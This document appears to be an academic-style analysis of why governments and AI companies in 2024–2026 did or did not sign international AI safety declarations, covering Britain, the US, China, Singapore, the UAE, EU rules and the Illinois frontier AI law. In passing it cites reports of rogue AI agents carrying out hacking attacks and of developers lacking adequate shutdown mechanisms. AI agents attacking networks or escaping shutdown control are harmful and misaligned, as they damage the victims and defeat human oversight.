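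Burnham belongs to the same party as Starmer, so a theory based on leaders' supporters would predict little change. His statements that month were cautious. Nation.Cymru reported that he wanted a "sweet spot" between being a "doom monger" and embracing AI without more safeguards, and that he would want to assure Trump of this. At the UN he offered Britain as an "honest broker" and promised to work towards common global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Britain's absence could be explained by a broker's reason to avoid endorsing a text that one side rejects, or by fear of offending Washington.

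In November, President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration. The evidence on when Britain signed is mixed. The Dutch government lists Britain as a signatory, but Britain was not among the six states that BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* named that day. The UK Government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that Burnham joined the discussion remotely but mentions no signature. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) notes that the text stayed open to new signatories. Britain therefore probably signed after the first announcement, without much publicity.

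Burnham was prime minister both when Britain declined to join the Call and when it signed the Paris text, so the change of leader cannot explain the difference. The United States signed neither, but its Treasury secretary took part in Macron's meeting, and that participation may have made it less awkward for Britain to sign.

The difference between the two texts is a better explanation. The Call's signatories asked for mandatory testing, while the Paris signatories agreed to use existing mechanisms and an international network for AI evaluation, a field in which Britain's institute already has expertise. If British ministers worried about losing access to American models, the Paris text, which OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, was much safer to support than a demand for compulsory tests. This is an inference, since no British official seems to have given that reason.

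New knowledge of the risks is a weaker explanation, mainly because of timing. Burnham gave his most urgent warning on 30 November, three weeks after Macron's meeting. He told a parliamentary committee that the AI Security Institute believed, without being certain, that capabilities could outpace human control, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also disclosed that a cyberattack using AI tools had taken some Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before. The warning and the attack came too late to influence a signature given around 9 November, but they might have influenced the decision if Britain joined at the end of the month.

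Burnham's tone had changed since September. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes his plan for a "Manchester Compact", a G20 agreement on four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers, and announces a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. According to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he said that the issue had become more prominent since he took office and that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too slow. He had become much more worried within ten weeks, which is fairly good evidence that information can change a government's priorities without a change of elite, though plans for a summit a year away are not yet a commitment.

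Britain has cooperated with other governments on AI safety more consistently than it has signed international commitments. It began a partnership with Canada on the science of AI safety in May 2024, under Sunak. The two governments renewed it in October 2026 and extended it to sharing sensitive information, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers announced plans to work more closely on testing and evaluation in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. Canada and Norway had both endorsed the Call, but Britain had not. The Canadian partnership survived two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, which suggests that elites matter less once officials have built a working relationship.

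### The American dialogue with China

Trump's government responded to the same incidents without joining any new multilateral text. That September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. But on 26 September, after he and Xi Jinping held a three-day summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

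Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because it led China by at least a year, and that he did not want to "open it up". A bilateral channel is compatible with his government's rejection of global governance because it gives no authority to an outside body and either side can stop using it. If an autonomous agent attacked a network in the other country, a quick message through the channel could help prevent the victim from treating the attack as deliberate. The Call for Control could not offer this because it did not include China.

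The talks continued despite a new dispute about chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced restrictions on remote access to advanced American chips. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two governments had by then agreed in principle to "explore" a mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents, but its scope and operation were still unclear. They had announced a channel nearly two months earlier and were apparently still deciding what it would do. Neither that article nor the Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the AI dialogue planned for November had taken place.

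The incidents are a plausible reason for the channel, given its subject and timing. But relations were also improving more generally. The leaders' earlier meetings in 2026 had produced a longer trade truce and a plan to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. The leaders may have seen AI as another subject on which they could show progress, and the public record does not show whether they were motivated by this, by concern about safety, or by both.

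A domestic setback for Trump made no visible difference either. His party lost ground in the midterm elections shortly before Shenzhen, but Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told the Global Times that Trump's basic approach to China was unchanged. This is only weak evidence against the elite explanation, because the same president was in office, the new Congress would not sit until January, and a president can exchange messages about incidents without a vote.

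### Why China joins some texts and avoids others

Xi has led China since 2012, so a change of leader cannot explain why China joined three of the four vague texts and none of the more specific ones.

Part of the pattern fits a Chinese preference for the UN, whose AI panel China voted to appoint. In July 2025, days after the American plan, the Chinese government published its own proposals for global AI governance. Davutoğlu summarises them as inclusive rule-making, respect for sovereignty, fair access to AI's benefits, and a role for the UN and new international institutions. Davutoğlu argues that the proposals help China present itself as a "rule-maker" and legitimise its state-led approach abroad, particularly where Western influence is fading. An institution that China helps to design would also be less likely to challenge the state's tight control of AI at home. Davutoğlu relies on public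 documents, which are better evidence of how China wants to be seen than of what its leaders privately want.

The 2025 Paris statement suited this programme well because it supported UN processes and put few demands on developers. China signed it alongside most of Europe on the same day that Vance warned against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes".

The Call's signatories asked UN members to explore creating an international institution, so a preference for such institutions does not explain China's absence. Nor did China reject the Call's central principle, that AI must always remain under human control. Xi said this in Shenzhen two months after the Call, in almost the same words.

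The practical demands are a more likely reason. Unlike most of the states that endorsed the text, China has frontier developers that would have to undergo the mandatory tests, and independent evaluators might learn about capabilities that Beijing considers strategic. The United States had not endorsed the Call either, so China would have been accepting limits that its main competitor refused. The United States also did not sign the 2025 Paris statement, but that mattered less because the statement placed no limits on anyone's models.

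Chinese leaders may also prefer institutions that China proposes itself. The Straits Times and BetaKit report China's absence from the two late-2026 texts but quote no Chinese explanation, so we can't choose confidently between these motives.

American pressure does not appear to have moved China's position on AI safety in either direction. China protested when the United States tightened its chip rules, but at a meeting three days later Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. The Chinese account of the meeting left out the chip dispute. Chinese leaders therefore seem to keep the two subjects separate, at least in public and over a few days.

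China's record is consistent with elite choice, because one stable group of leaders could support some texts and not others. But the record can't establish that other Chinese leaders would have chosen differently. That would require evidence of disagreement within the leadership, which outsiders rarely get.

### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are small, rich states with close ties to both great powers. Both joined the Bletchley Declaration, as the UK government records. In 2026 both endorsed the Call for Control and signed the San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. Neither had a political change that would explain these choices. Lawrence Wong became Singapore's prime minister in 2024, but he belongs to the same party as his predecessor, and the UAE has had the same president since 2022.

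Wong wrote publicly that Singapore wants to benefit from AI but must guard against the risks as the technology becomes more powerful, and that cross-border risks require international cooperation. He also wanted practical ways to involve more countries, The Straits Times reported. His explanation emphasises risk, and he endorsed the Call within weeks of the incidents. However, a leader has little reason to mention foreign pressure in such a statement, so the omission doesn't show that there was none. There is even less evidence about the UAE's reasons, because the same article lists it as an endorser without quoting any Emirati official.

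Both governments have reason to care about American chip rules. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent computing time on American chips in another country's data centre. The rule of 16 November is meant to close that gap. Data-centre operators in third countries may have to turn away customers, and the United States gains some control over how companies use equipment abroad. Singapore is especially exposed because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run large data centres there.

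The rule came eight weeks after both states endorsed the Call, so it cannot explain those endorsements. Both governments already knew that Washington could limit their access to chips, yet they endorsed a text that Washington had not, so this dependence was not enough to make them copy its position. The rule also came one day after both signed the San Francisco Declaration, but the dates alone don't show whether they knew it was coming or signed in the hope of better treatment. The rule targets Chinese access to computing, and nothing in the published accounts connects it with a state's position on AI safety. A better test would be whether either government withdrew its support for the Call after Washington made chip access depend on doing so.

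Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a theory of how such states gain influence. Tran calls them "technological swing states" because they have real technical capacity and room to manoeuvre but lack the power to impose rules on others. Tran argues that AI systems are hard to see inside, and that if the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about their models, they need audits and certificates that both can trust. A capable state between them can provide these and so influence the rules.

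Tran describes three strategies, each with a case.

| State | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay and hedging | Obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China |
| Singapore | Selective alignment | Works with the United States, China and the EU on separate tasks |
| India | Normative intermediation | Used its 2023 G20 summit to turn discussion towards development and inclusion |

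South Korea and Singapore differ because of what each would lose by choosing between the United States and China. South Korea sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, while it relied on the United States for security and equipment. Its factories are expensive and hard to redirect, so delaying the choice makes sense. Singapore's strengths, such as data governance and technical standards, are easier to adapt, so it can join one initiative after another without committing permanently to either side.

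Singapore's later decisions to endorse the Call and sign in San Francisco fit this account. Tran wrote the paper before the New Delhi summit, so these decisions did not influence the theory. South Korea's absence from both late-2026 safety texts also resembles delay, and India continued to emphasize access and development at its New Delhi summit.

The theory would have fitted other outcomes almost as easily. If Singapore had stayed off the Call, we could have described that as hedging, and Tran allows that the three strategies can operate together or change over time. Tran claims that the cases fit the argument but explicitly does not offer "a fully specified causal theory". Tran also does not assume that governments choose these strategies deliberately, so we cannot use the paper to judge whether another Singaporean elite would have acted differently. The UAE is not one of the paper's cases.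 Its 2026 record looks like selective alignment, but it did not join the military text that Singapore signed, and without stated reasons the label describes its behaviour more than it explains it.

### How the changes compare with the predictions

The table covers ten pairs of decisions. "Yes" means a factor changed between the two decisions in a way that would predict the move. "No" means it stayed the same or changed in a way that would predict the opposite.

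The leader or ruling party had not changed in seven rows, so a "no" under "Who governs" rules out turnover as the cause but does not show that elites were unimportant. The text is marked "yes" in eight rows, partly because any two texts differ and a relevant difference is easy to find afterwards. The Singaporean and Emirati rows count against the textual explanation, since both governments later endorsed a more specific text. This evidence is modest, because the Call's demands fell mainly on other countries' companies.

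The first British row fits both main explanations, because the governing party and the American position had both changed. The change of party is a weak explanation, though, because Starmer's government had signed the Council of Europe's convention.

| Change | Who governs | Outside pressure | Text | New knowledge of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US signs in Seoul (2024), refuses the Paris statement (2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
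| US refuses the Paris statement (2025), endorses New Delhi (2026) | No | No | Yes | No |
| US rejects global governance (February 2026), agrees to an AI channel with China (September 2026) | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Britain signs in Seoul (2024), refuses the Paris statement (2025) | Yes, weakly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain refuses the Paris statement (2025), endorses New Delhi (2026) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
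| Britain endorses New Delhi (February 2026), stays off the Call (September 2026) | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain stays off the Call (September 2026), signs the Paris Declaration (November 2026 or soon after) | No | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| China signs the Paris statement (2025), stays off the Call (2026) | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Singapore joins Bletchley (2023), endorses the more specific Call (2026) | No | No | No | Yes |
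| UAE joins Bletchley (2023), endorses the more specific Call (2026) | No | No | No | Yes, on timing alone |

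## Where elite-centred explanations fail for technology regulation

Most of the evidence so far concerns what national governments sign. How companies build and test frontier AI also depends on the companies themselves, officials who work directly with their foreign counterparts, legislators abroad and state governments in federal countries. An elite-centred explanation fails when these actors would have produced the same result whichever politicians held national office, or when the politicians' decision to sign made no difference. Defenders of the explanation usually have a reply, and some replies are good, but others save it only by making it so broad that no evidence could count against it.

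### Companies that sign for themselves

A minister can promise that independent experts will test frontier models, but company staff know which models exist, what those models did during training and who can use them. Even prosecutors have trouble getting this information. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that nobody knew the full extent of the company's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, but whoever is right, outsiders depend on the company for much of the evidence.

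Companies can also make commitments that their own government avoids. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal company controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Six weeks later, two of the six companies signed the Paris Declaration, which their government did not sign.

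| Company | Home country | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Google | United States | Yes | No |
| Meta | United States | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | United States | Yes | No |
| xAI | United States | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | United States | No | Yes |
| Mistral | France | No | Yes |

Published lists of the companies in Paris differ slightly. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) relays Canada's list of ten companies, which includes Sakana AI of Japan. The Dutch list has nine and omits Sakana.

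All seven American companies in the table operated under the same US president, yet three signed in Paris and four did not. Neither national leadership nor foreign pressure on Washington can explain that difference. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that Google and Meta were absent but gives no reason, so they may have objected to the text or not been invited.

Companies also influence rules before governments adopt them. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, then a new French developer, had lobbied against such rules. One of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold call Mistral a partial case of regulatory capture, in which a company turns regulators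 away from the public interest and towards its own. "Partial" seems right, because the final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the largest.

An American decision on chips is harder for an elite-centred theory to explain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The same president was in office and no foreign government is known to have forced the decision, so corporate influence is a plausible cause, though Trump may have wanted the sales for his own reasons.

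Lobbying influences technology regulation but does not reliably predict it, because companies sometimes lose. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this as one of a run of setbacks for the industry.

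Counting executives as elites would leave an elite-centred theory unable to predict whether a regulation passes, although excluding them may seem artificial when Huang has a closer relationship with the president than most senators do. Suppose a government wants mandatory tests and the companies oppose them. We could credit political elites if the tests became law and business elites if they didn't, so either outcome would fit the theory. The broader definition also obscures the difference that matters most here, between people who can commit a state and people who can commit only a company.

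A narrower version of the reply is that some executives may be among the supporters a leader needs, because of their money or the publicity they control. To test this, a researcher would have to use donations or appointments to identify these executives before the decision, then compare them with executives of similar companies who have no such ties. If the connected executives got the policies they wanted more often, leaders' dependence on their support would explain part of what looks like corporate power. If all large companies got what they wanted about equally often, control of the technology would be the better explanation.

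A more persuasive reply is that governments tolerate corporate power and could stop doing so. Matthias Spielkamp, the head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued in response to the Call for Control that politicians were losing control over the companies, not the technology, cash.ch reported. In his view, the EU and the American government could already enforce existing laws on computer attacks, hold developers liable and threaten executives with prison. He is probably right that both have powers they have not fully used. But Norway and Kenya, which endorsed the Call, have no frontier developer to prosecute. Corporate control of the models is partly Washington's choice, but most governments have to work with it.

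### Institutes that changed their names and kept working

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States already belonged to an international network of government AI institutes. These institutes test advanced models, and their staff need to agree on methods because London's results are of little use in Tokyo if the two institutes measured different things. That gives the staff a reason to keep cooperating whoever governs. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a legal scholar, argued in *A New World Order* (2004) that regulators, judges and other officials already conducted much of international government through direct contact with their foreign counterparts.

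The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of an agreement that governments reached at the Seoul summit. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, about two weeks after Trump's election. The network and its British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, just after the Paris summit, and in June the US Commerce Department renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United States was still a member.

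The work continued under the new names. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the American and British institutes had tested their systems for weaknesses. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris signatories of November 2026 recognised the network as a way to make evaluation methods and results more comparable. The leaders of Britain and Japan both emphasised their institutes' expertise around the time of that meeting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

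Biden and Trump disagreed openly about international AI governance, but both kept the United States in the network. Anyone predicting American conduct from Kratsios's speech in New Delhi would have expected the country to leave. The elite-centred explanation therefore fails to explain membership. The partnership between the British and Canadian governments also survived changes of prime minister in both countries.

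Defenders of the elite-centred explanation can point to the name changes. New political leaders changed the American institute's purpose, and the network's members may have chosen a more neutral title partly to accommodate the American government. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the American delegation to the Paris summit left out the institute's staff. Leaders could also have closed the institute or ordered it to leave the network, but did neither.

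The institutes' new names are a good argument for the influence of leaders. "Measurement" is a narrower aim than "safety", and if the institutes stopped studying some dangers because of the change, the new leaders affected the substance of the work. The argument that leaders could have ended the cooperation is weaker, because leaders can stop many activities they never think about. Their inaction is evidence of a preference only if someone asked them to decide. There is no known case of an institute continuing to cooperate after a head of government ordered it to stop. We therefore know that this cooperation can survive political indifference, but we don't know whether it could survive hostility.

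Expert cooperation has also reflected the main political division. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute's survey of AI governance, China launched its own AI safety institute shortly before the 2025 Paris summit. But China was not a founding member of the network. Chinese specialists need reliable tests as much as British ones do, so if technical need were enough, there would be little reason to exclude them. Governments therefore probably decide who may cooperate and leave the experts to decide how. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made a similar distinction in November 2026 when, according to Libnanews, she called for more technical exchange but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

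### Rules that reach other countries through the market

A company may follow a foreign rule even if its own government has never agreed to it. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 because the EU so often writes the rule. In Bradford's account, the effect requires a market too large to abandon, regulators with the capacity and the will to set strict rules, and companies that cannot avoid those rules by moving production. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper for companies than maintaining several.

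To illustrate the last condition, suppose a company earns $10 billion a year in Europe and $30 billion elsewhere. A new European rule would reduce its profits wherever it complies, and building a separate European version of its product would also cost money.

| Loss of profit where the rule applies | Cost of a separate version | Profit if it obeys everywhere | Profit with two versions | Profit if it leaves Europe |
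|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 billion | **$38 billion** | $36.5 billion | $30 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $38 billion | **$38.5 billion** | $30 billion |
| 30% | $8 billion | $28 billion | $29 billion | **$30 billion** |

The bold figure marks the company's best choice. People outside Europe benefit from the European rule only in the first row. The European market is the same size in all three rows, so market size alone can't produce the effect.

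Data protection is the standard example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft and Facebook both had to comply in Europe, but they made different choices about users elsewhere. Microsoft extended the main rights under the regulation to its consumers around the world. Facebook moved the contracts of more than 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, where the new law would not cover them.

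The GDPR also influenced foreign governments. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Japan added special rules for European data and was judged adequate in January 2019. Offering a government this reward counts as geopolitical pressure. Neither an elite-centred theory nor a pressure theory of state commitments applies to Microsoft's decision, because the EU offered the American government nothing, and that government made no decision.

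Lancieri and colleagues doubt that the effect will occur for AI in the short to medium term. They treat regulation as a game in which a government sets a rule, companies comply or evade, the government enforces the rule or tolerates evasion, and companies can then leave. Several governments play this game at once and compete for investment. Lancieri and colleagues argue that states consider AI too important to security and economic independence to accept one another's standards, and they expect cooperation only where it brings clear economic gains. They cite Meta and Apple, which delayed or withheld their latest AI products in Europe because of legal uncertainty. Both companies behaved as in the third row of the table, at least for a time.

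Enforcement could also fail. Lancieri and colleagues claim that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing the GDPR. They make this strong claim only in passing, but it identifies a weakness in the EU's position, because a company has little reason to adopt a rule worldwide if it can ignore that rule in Ireland.

Later evidence is mixed. In May 2026 OpenAI released a safety framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. A large market therefore influenced a company's general policy, but that market was American. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly allowed developers with suitable safety protocols to satisfy one of its main requirements by agreeing to be bound by the safety rules adopted under Article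 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. GIGA also describes South Africa's AI policy framework as similar to the EU's. Legislators and officials have thus borrowed from the EU, but governments choose whether to copy EU rules, and the Illinois proposal is not yet law.

A difference between the laws could provide a better test of whether EU rules change what companies publish elsewhere. The EU's stricter duties for general-purpose models begin at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, while the laws of the three American states start at 10²⁶, a gap that Mondaq also notes. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the stricter European duties but not under the American laws. If companies publish the same safety information about such models in countries without any AI law, EU law is the likely cause, but if they publish it only in Europe, the law's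 effect is limited to Europe.

Some European rules may have worldwide effects that are hard to see. A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it in Europe has also tested the model it sells in Brazil, because the two are usually identical. But a company can switch on labels, age checks and product features for one region only. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about training and testing than for rules about how people use a product.

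Proponents of elite-centred explanations can fairly reply that European leaders chose these rules and can reverse them. GIGA reports that the EU was already signalling a move towards deregulation in 2025. But European leaders' choices do not help explain how a company in Singapore or California responds to the rules, since the governments there may have had no part in the decision.

### An Illinois law that the White House did not want

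In a federation, the national government may refuse a rule that one of its states adopts. The United States did not endorse the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois had signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, two and a half months before leaders launched the Call. The Act's requirements partly overlap with the Call's.

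The Illinois Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, these large developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and measure catastrophic risk, when they would limit a model and how they use outside evaluators. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. They must also hire an independent auditor every year, which no other American state required.

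Mondaq explains that the law applies to any frontier developer whose models people in Illinois can use, wherever the company is based. California and New York have similar laws without the annual audit. The three states have about a fifth of the American population, but lawmakers estimate that they make up roughly 40% of the country's AI market, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). That estimate comes from supporters of the legislation, but a developer could hardly give up all three states even if the true share were half as large.

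Trump had tried to prevent such laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026, five days before Pritzker signed the Act, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws. None of these measures was a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out, and a president cannot repeal a state's laws.

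Congress can override state laws but had refused to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The president's party controlled the Senate, so his own legislators helped preserve the states' power to regulate AI.

Party explains part of what the states did with that power. Pritzker, a Democrat, blamed Washington's inaction on politicians "captive to special interests", but the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes a broad federal override and plans to reintroduce a bill that would require safety protocols and incident reports. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, also a Republican, asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier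 models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

Corporate support is another possible explanation for the Illinois law. OpenAI endorsed the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. Perhaps a state can regulate frontier developers only when they agree. The audit requirement is modest evidence against this, since TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to it but the legislature kept it.

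California offers a stronger case of a state acting against a company it needs. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026, half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and deceiving the public, and he wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He has only filed the claim so far, but if he wins, a state court will have imposed conditions on frontier AI without a decision by the president or Congress.

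Structural conditions may also make this kind of regulation more likely. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance*, compared how eight countries govern AI and found that rich states with strong research tend to spread authority among companies and local governments. That would make American state laws less surprising whoever is president. But their explanation uses three conditions (income, research capacity and ethical risk). Even if each is simply high or low, there are eight possible combinations, so there may be only one country for each, which is very little evidence. Their model also leaves out who governs, so it can't show that leaders matter less than structure.

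Defenders of elite-centred explanations can best reply by pointing to Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits gave Colorado a reason to revise the law, though it may also have had reasons of its own. National leaders may therefore get much of what they want without winning in court.

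National elections could still decide whether Illinois keeps its audit requirement, although national elites did not create it. The Act's ban on false statements begins in January 2027, but developers do not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Congress therefore has time to override those duties before they begin. An earlier version of the main House bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Representative Lori Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, Lau and colleagues report.

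International comparisons usually record one position for the whole United States. A count of federal signatures alone would leave out both the Illinois law and the framework OpenAI released on the day the state's House passed the law. The error is probably larger for federations such as the United States than for Britain or France, where the national government has more control over company law.

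### Promises that states would have kept anyway

Even a government that signs an agreement willingly may change nothing. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1996) explains why. It responded to scholars who had observed that states usually keep their treaty promises and had concluded that punishment mattered little. The paper argues that many treaties achieve high compliance because they are shallow, asking states to do roughly what they would have done anyway. It measures the "depth" of an agreement by how far the agreement moves states from that baseline.

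Suppose two countries promise each other extra safety tests on frontier models, and suppose each unit of testing takes 3 points from the country that does it but gives each country 2 points by reducing a shared danger. Neither would test alone, because it would lose 1 point overall. If both do one unit, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. A country that cheats while the other complies gains 2.

| Extra units each country promises | Gain to each if both comply | Gain to a country that cheats alone | Temptation to cheat |
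|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The first agreement would have a perfect compliance record but no value. The last would be ten times as valuable as the second, but it needs a punishment worth more than 10 to stop a country from cheating. If governments know that nobody will punish violations, they have good reason to write shallow agreements. Comparing compliance rates across agreements could be misleading, because the most ambitious agreement might have the worst record. The nuclear treaty raised a similar problem, since states that never wanted a bomb could join easily.

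The Council of Europe's AI convention fits the argument fairly well. Of its 21 signatories, only the EU has ratified it, and it did so after the AI Act had become law. The only party to accept a binding obligation had therefore already written most of it into its own law.

A single ratification in two years is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on cybercrime also needed five ratifications, including three from member states. It took more than two and a half years to come into effect, from November 2001 to July 2004, and dozens of states have joined since. Parliaments are often slow to ratify even when governments are willing. The EU's ratification also covers 27 countries, so one ratification out of 21 understates how many people the AI convention might eventually affect. If the other signatories have still not ratified by 2028, slow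 parliaments will be a much less convincing explanation.

The companies that made safety commitments at Seoul in May 2024 provide some evidence of how signatories act after signing. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and their co-authors found that twelve of the twenty companies had published frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

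The assessment's criteria come from established practice in other industries and demand more than the companies agreed to at Seoul, so these results do not mean that the companies broke 65% or more of their promises. The assessment also covers what companies wrote, whereas an audit of compliance would have to examine what they did with particular models. In August 2025, *Time* reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before publishing adequate safety information. Google maintained that it was meeting its commitments, and without an agreed auditor there is no obvious way to settle such disputes.

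Most of the companies with frameworks would probably have written something similar without the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before it. The commitments may have mattered more to companies such as Amazon and Nvidia, which published theirs afterwards, though their customers and investors might have demanded the same thing. A fair estimate of the summit's effect would leave out the early publishers and compare the rest with similar companies that did not sign.

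The wording of the Paris Declaration is an unusually clear sign that its commitments are shallow. Its developers agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets a government institute test its models can keep that promise without doing anything new. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms may require more of companies, because the 2026 incidents suggest that some lacked adequate ones.

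If signatures change so little, even a complete explanation of who signs would reveal little about AI regulation. Defenders of the elite-centred explanation can answer that leaders choose how demanding an agreement is as well as whether to join it. A government that wants no limits on its companies will negotiate for empty wording and then sign, so its preferences appear in the text rather than the list of signatories. This seems right, and researchers can check it by comparing early drafts with what each delegation asked for. It also means elites who want real limits may have to settle for an empty text if they need the agreement of those who don't.

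A smaller group could avoid that problem. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that a regime can become deeper if the most willing states start it and admit others after the rules are in place. The Paris Declaration has nine states and is open to new signatories, so it could develop this way. But it includes neither the United States nor China, where companies build most frontier models, and a group gains little depth by leaving those two countries out.
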